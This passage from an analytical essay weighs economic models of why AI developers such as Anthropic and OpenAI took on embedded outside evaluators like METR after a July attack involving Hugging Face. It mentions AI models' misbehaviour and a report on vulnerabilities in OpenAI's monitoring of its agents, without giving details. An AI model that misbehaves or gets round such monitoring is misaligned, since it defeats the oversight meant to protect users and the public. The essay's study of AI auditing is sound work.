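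| Disclosure to an audience | Once one developer opens up, silence makes its rivals look worse | OpenAI followed, on narrower terms | The White House asked all six companies |
| Developer-pays | Developers choose their evaluators and restrict what they publish | Both did, but METR got the strongest rights without charging a fee | Developers wanted to protect trade secrets |
| Legal pressure | More tests where the EU requires them, few deep ones elsewhere | Deep access came through voluntary agreements | Developers hoped to avoid stricter laws |

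The private-benefit model can explain the increase if the July attack made developers more worried about their own systems. In the earlier example of a release with a hidden flaw, the developer put the chance of a flaw at 10%, but would prefer the deep audit to the light one only if that chance were above 37%. An embedded team that studies internal models need not delay a release, however, and without the $12 million loss from delay, the threshold falls to 17%. If having outsiders on site also doubled the expected loss from leaks, to $12 million, the threshold would be 27%. One alarming incident could plausibly raise a developer's estimate that far.

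The order of events fits this model less well. The incident happened at OpenAI, but Anthropic made the first commitment and gave broader access. Anthropic may also have learned something about its own models, since ITPro reports that the attack led to a wave of admissions about similar misbehaviour.

The hidden-effort model did worse. In the inspection game, a higher penalty for careless developers leads evaluators to work less. OpenAI faced more public anger and then a lawsuit, yet evaluators committed far more staff to examining it. But evaluators also stood to gain more attention and donations from finding problems, and OpenAI gave them better access, which makes their effort more productive. These two changes could have outweighed the effect of the higher penalty. The model also assumes that the developer can't see how much effort the evaluator makes, which is less realistic when the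 evaluator works in the developer's office.

The model's most important prediction is that developers will be more careful when their effort is visible, but nobody has yet shown whether this happened at either company. The model also predicts which developers will agree to be examined. In the example where developers chose their own evaluators, hiring a strong one when rivals did not made sense only if it brought in a lot of trust revenue. Anthropic's decision to move alone therefore suggests that it expected a large reward from customers, investors or politicians, or was confident its rivals would follow. It might also simply care about safety, a motive the example leaves out.

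The example may exaggerate how much Anthropic gave up, because a developer gives up less by agreeing to be watched than by agreeing to slow down. In the example, hiring a strong evaluator obliged the developer to work safely. METR can report unsafe work at Anthropic, but Gyges objects that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

The disclosure model fits the sequence of events best. Anthropic promised access, Altman promised the same within days, and OpenAI would have stood out if it had done nothing. The model also explains why critics focused on the gap between the promise and the terms, since an audience that can compare two developers will notice which one offers less. But Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. The accord may have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet.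 There is also no evidence that customers paid either company more, so the audience that mattered may have been politicians and the press.

If developers mostly wanted lenient evaluators, we would expect them to drop the ones that found serious flaws. But after METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on vulnerabilities in its monitoring, OpenAI made a preliminary agreement with METR in November for another assessment of the same kind. In the leniency example, this would mean that an honest report had much less than a 100% chance of losing the evaluator its client. OpenAI had kept most of the report private, though, so we can't tell from this how it would react to an equally critical public one.

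METR's account of the Hugging Face investigation is the clearest evidence of pressure on an evaluator. METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with developers, and that it worried a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. The account fits the earlier argument that an evaluator can depend on a developer without taking a fee. Gyges adds that some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that METR shares a research centre with some developers' employees.

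Anthropic pays Accenture, not METR, but METR has stronger access and publication rights. The developer-pays model would explain this if Anthropic wanted a dependent evaluator for most of its testing, but METR's longer record with frontier models explains it just as well. Anthropic has acknowledged the conflict of interest and, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not depend on the company financially, a standard that will be hard to meet for an evaluator it pays directly.

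Existing law explains little of the change, since no US law required embedded evaluators. The threat of future law may explain more. Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and a developer that accepted outside evaluators voluntarily could argue that it did not need a legal duty to do so. Developers trying to avoid regulation would offer enough access to satisfy politicians and reduce it once the threat passed, whereas developers that feared fines or lawsuits would keep their evaluators for as long as the liability lasted.

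### Google, Meta and xAI

A good model should also explain why some developers buy less than others. Google, Meta and xAI have promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, but we can't tell from the promise how deep the audits will be. Like a law that requires only "an audit", the deadline gives a reluctant developer a reason to choose a light one. Google and Meta took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report in the spring, but xAI did not.

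If these three companies buy shallower audits than Anthropic, the disclosure model would explain the difference by who their customers are. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, and advertisers probably care less than banks or hospitals about how a developer monitors its AI agents. If that explanation is right, a scandal at OpenAI should have little lasting effect on the audits Google and Meta buy. The private-benefit model would instead explain the difference by the lack of an incident as damaging as the one at OpenAI, in which case an incident of their own should quickly persuade them to buy deeper audits.

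Developers might also be unable to find evaluators. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, and six of them were at Anthropic. Six-person teams at all six companies that signed the accord would require 36 people. A developer that wanted a deep assessment might therefore have to wait, or hire a consulting firm with less experience of frontier models.

### Why the test is weak

The sample of developers is small, and they influence each other. The six companies signed the same pledge, so their decisions are closer to one observation than to six. If they had decided independently, and each had been equally likely to increase or reduce its use of auditors, the chance of all six increasing it would have been 1 in 64. An increase by all six would then have been strong evidence that something had raised demand.

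Several possible causes also occurred within about four months: the attack on Hugging Face, public promises by rival developers, a White House accord, new legislation in Congress and a lawsuit. Anthropic's earlier work with METR suggests that its demand for audits was already rising before any of these. To separate the causes, we would need to compare developers that experienced some of them but not others. A frontier developer outside the United States would be a useful comparison, because the accord did not cover it.

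Most of the models also predict the same direction of change, so an increase does little to distinguish them. Suppose one model gave an 80% chance that deep audits would become more common in late 2026, and another gave 70%. If an analyst initially thought the two models equally likely to be right, seeing the increase would raise the first model's probability only from 50% to 53%. Forecasts of the number of evaluators, the length of their stay or their publication rights would test the models much better, but none of the models produces such forecasts without further assumptions.

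Those assumptions are easy to adjust after a developer has made its choice. Anthropic's decision fits the private-benefit model if the company privately raised its estimate of the risk, and it fits the visible-effort model if the company expected a large gain in trust. Outsiders can't observe the estimate or the expectation. The models of Bova, Catalini and their colleagues rest on theory and illustrative values, which neither group estimated from frontier developers' audit decisions. The private-benefit example requires at least six numbers for each developer, including the chance of a flaw and the loss from leaks. The public record mostly shows one choice per developer, and many combinations of those numbers would explain that choice equally well.
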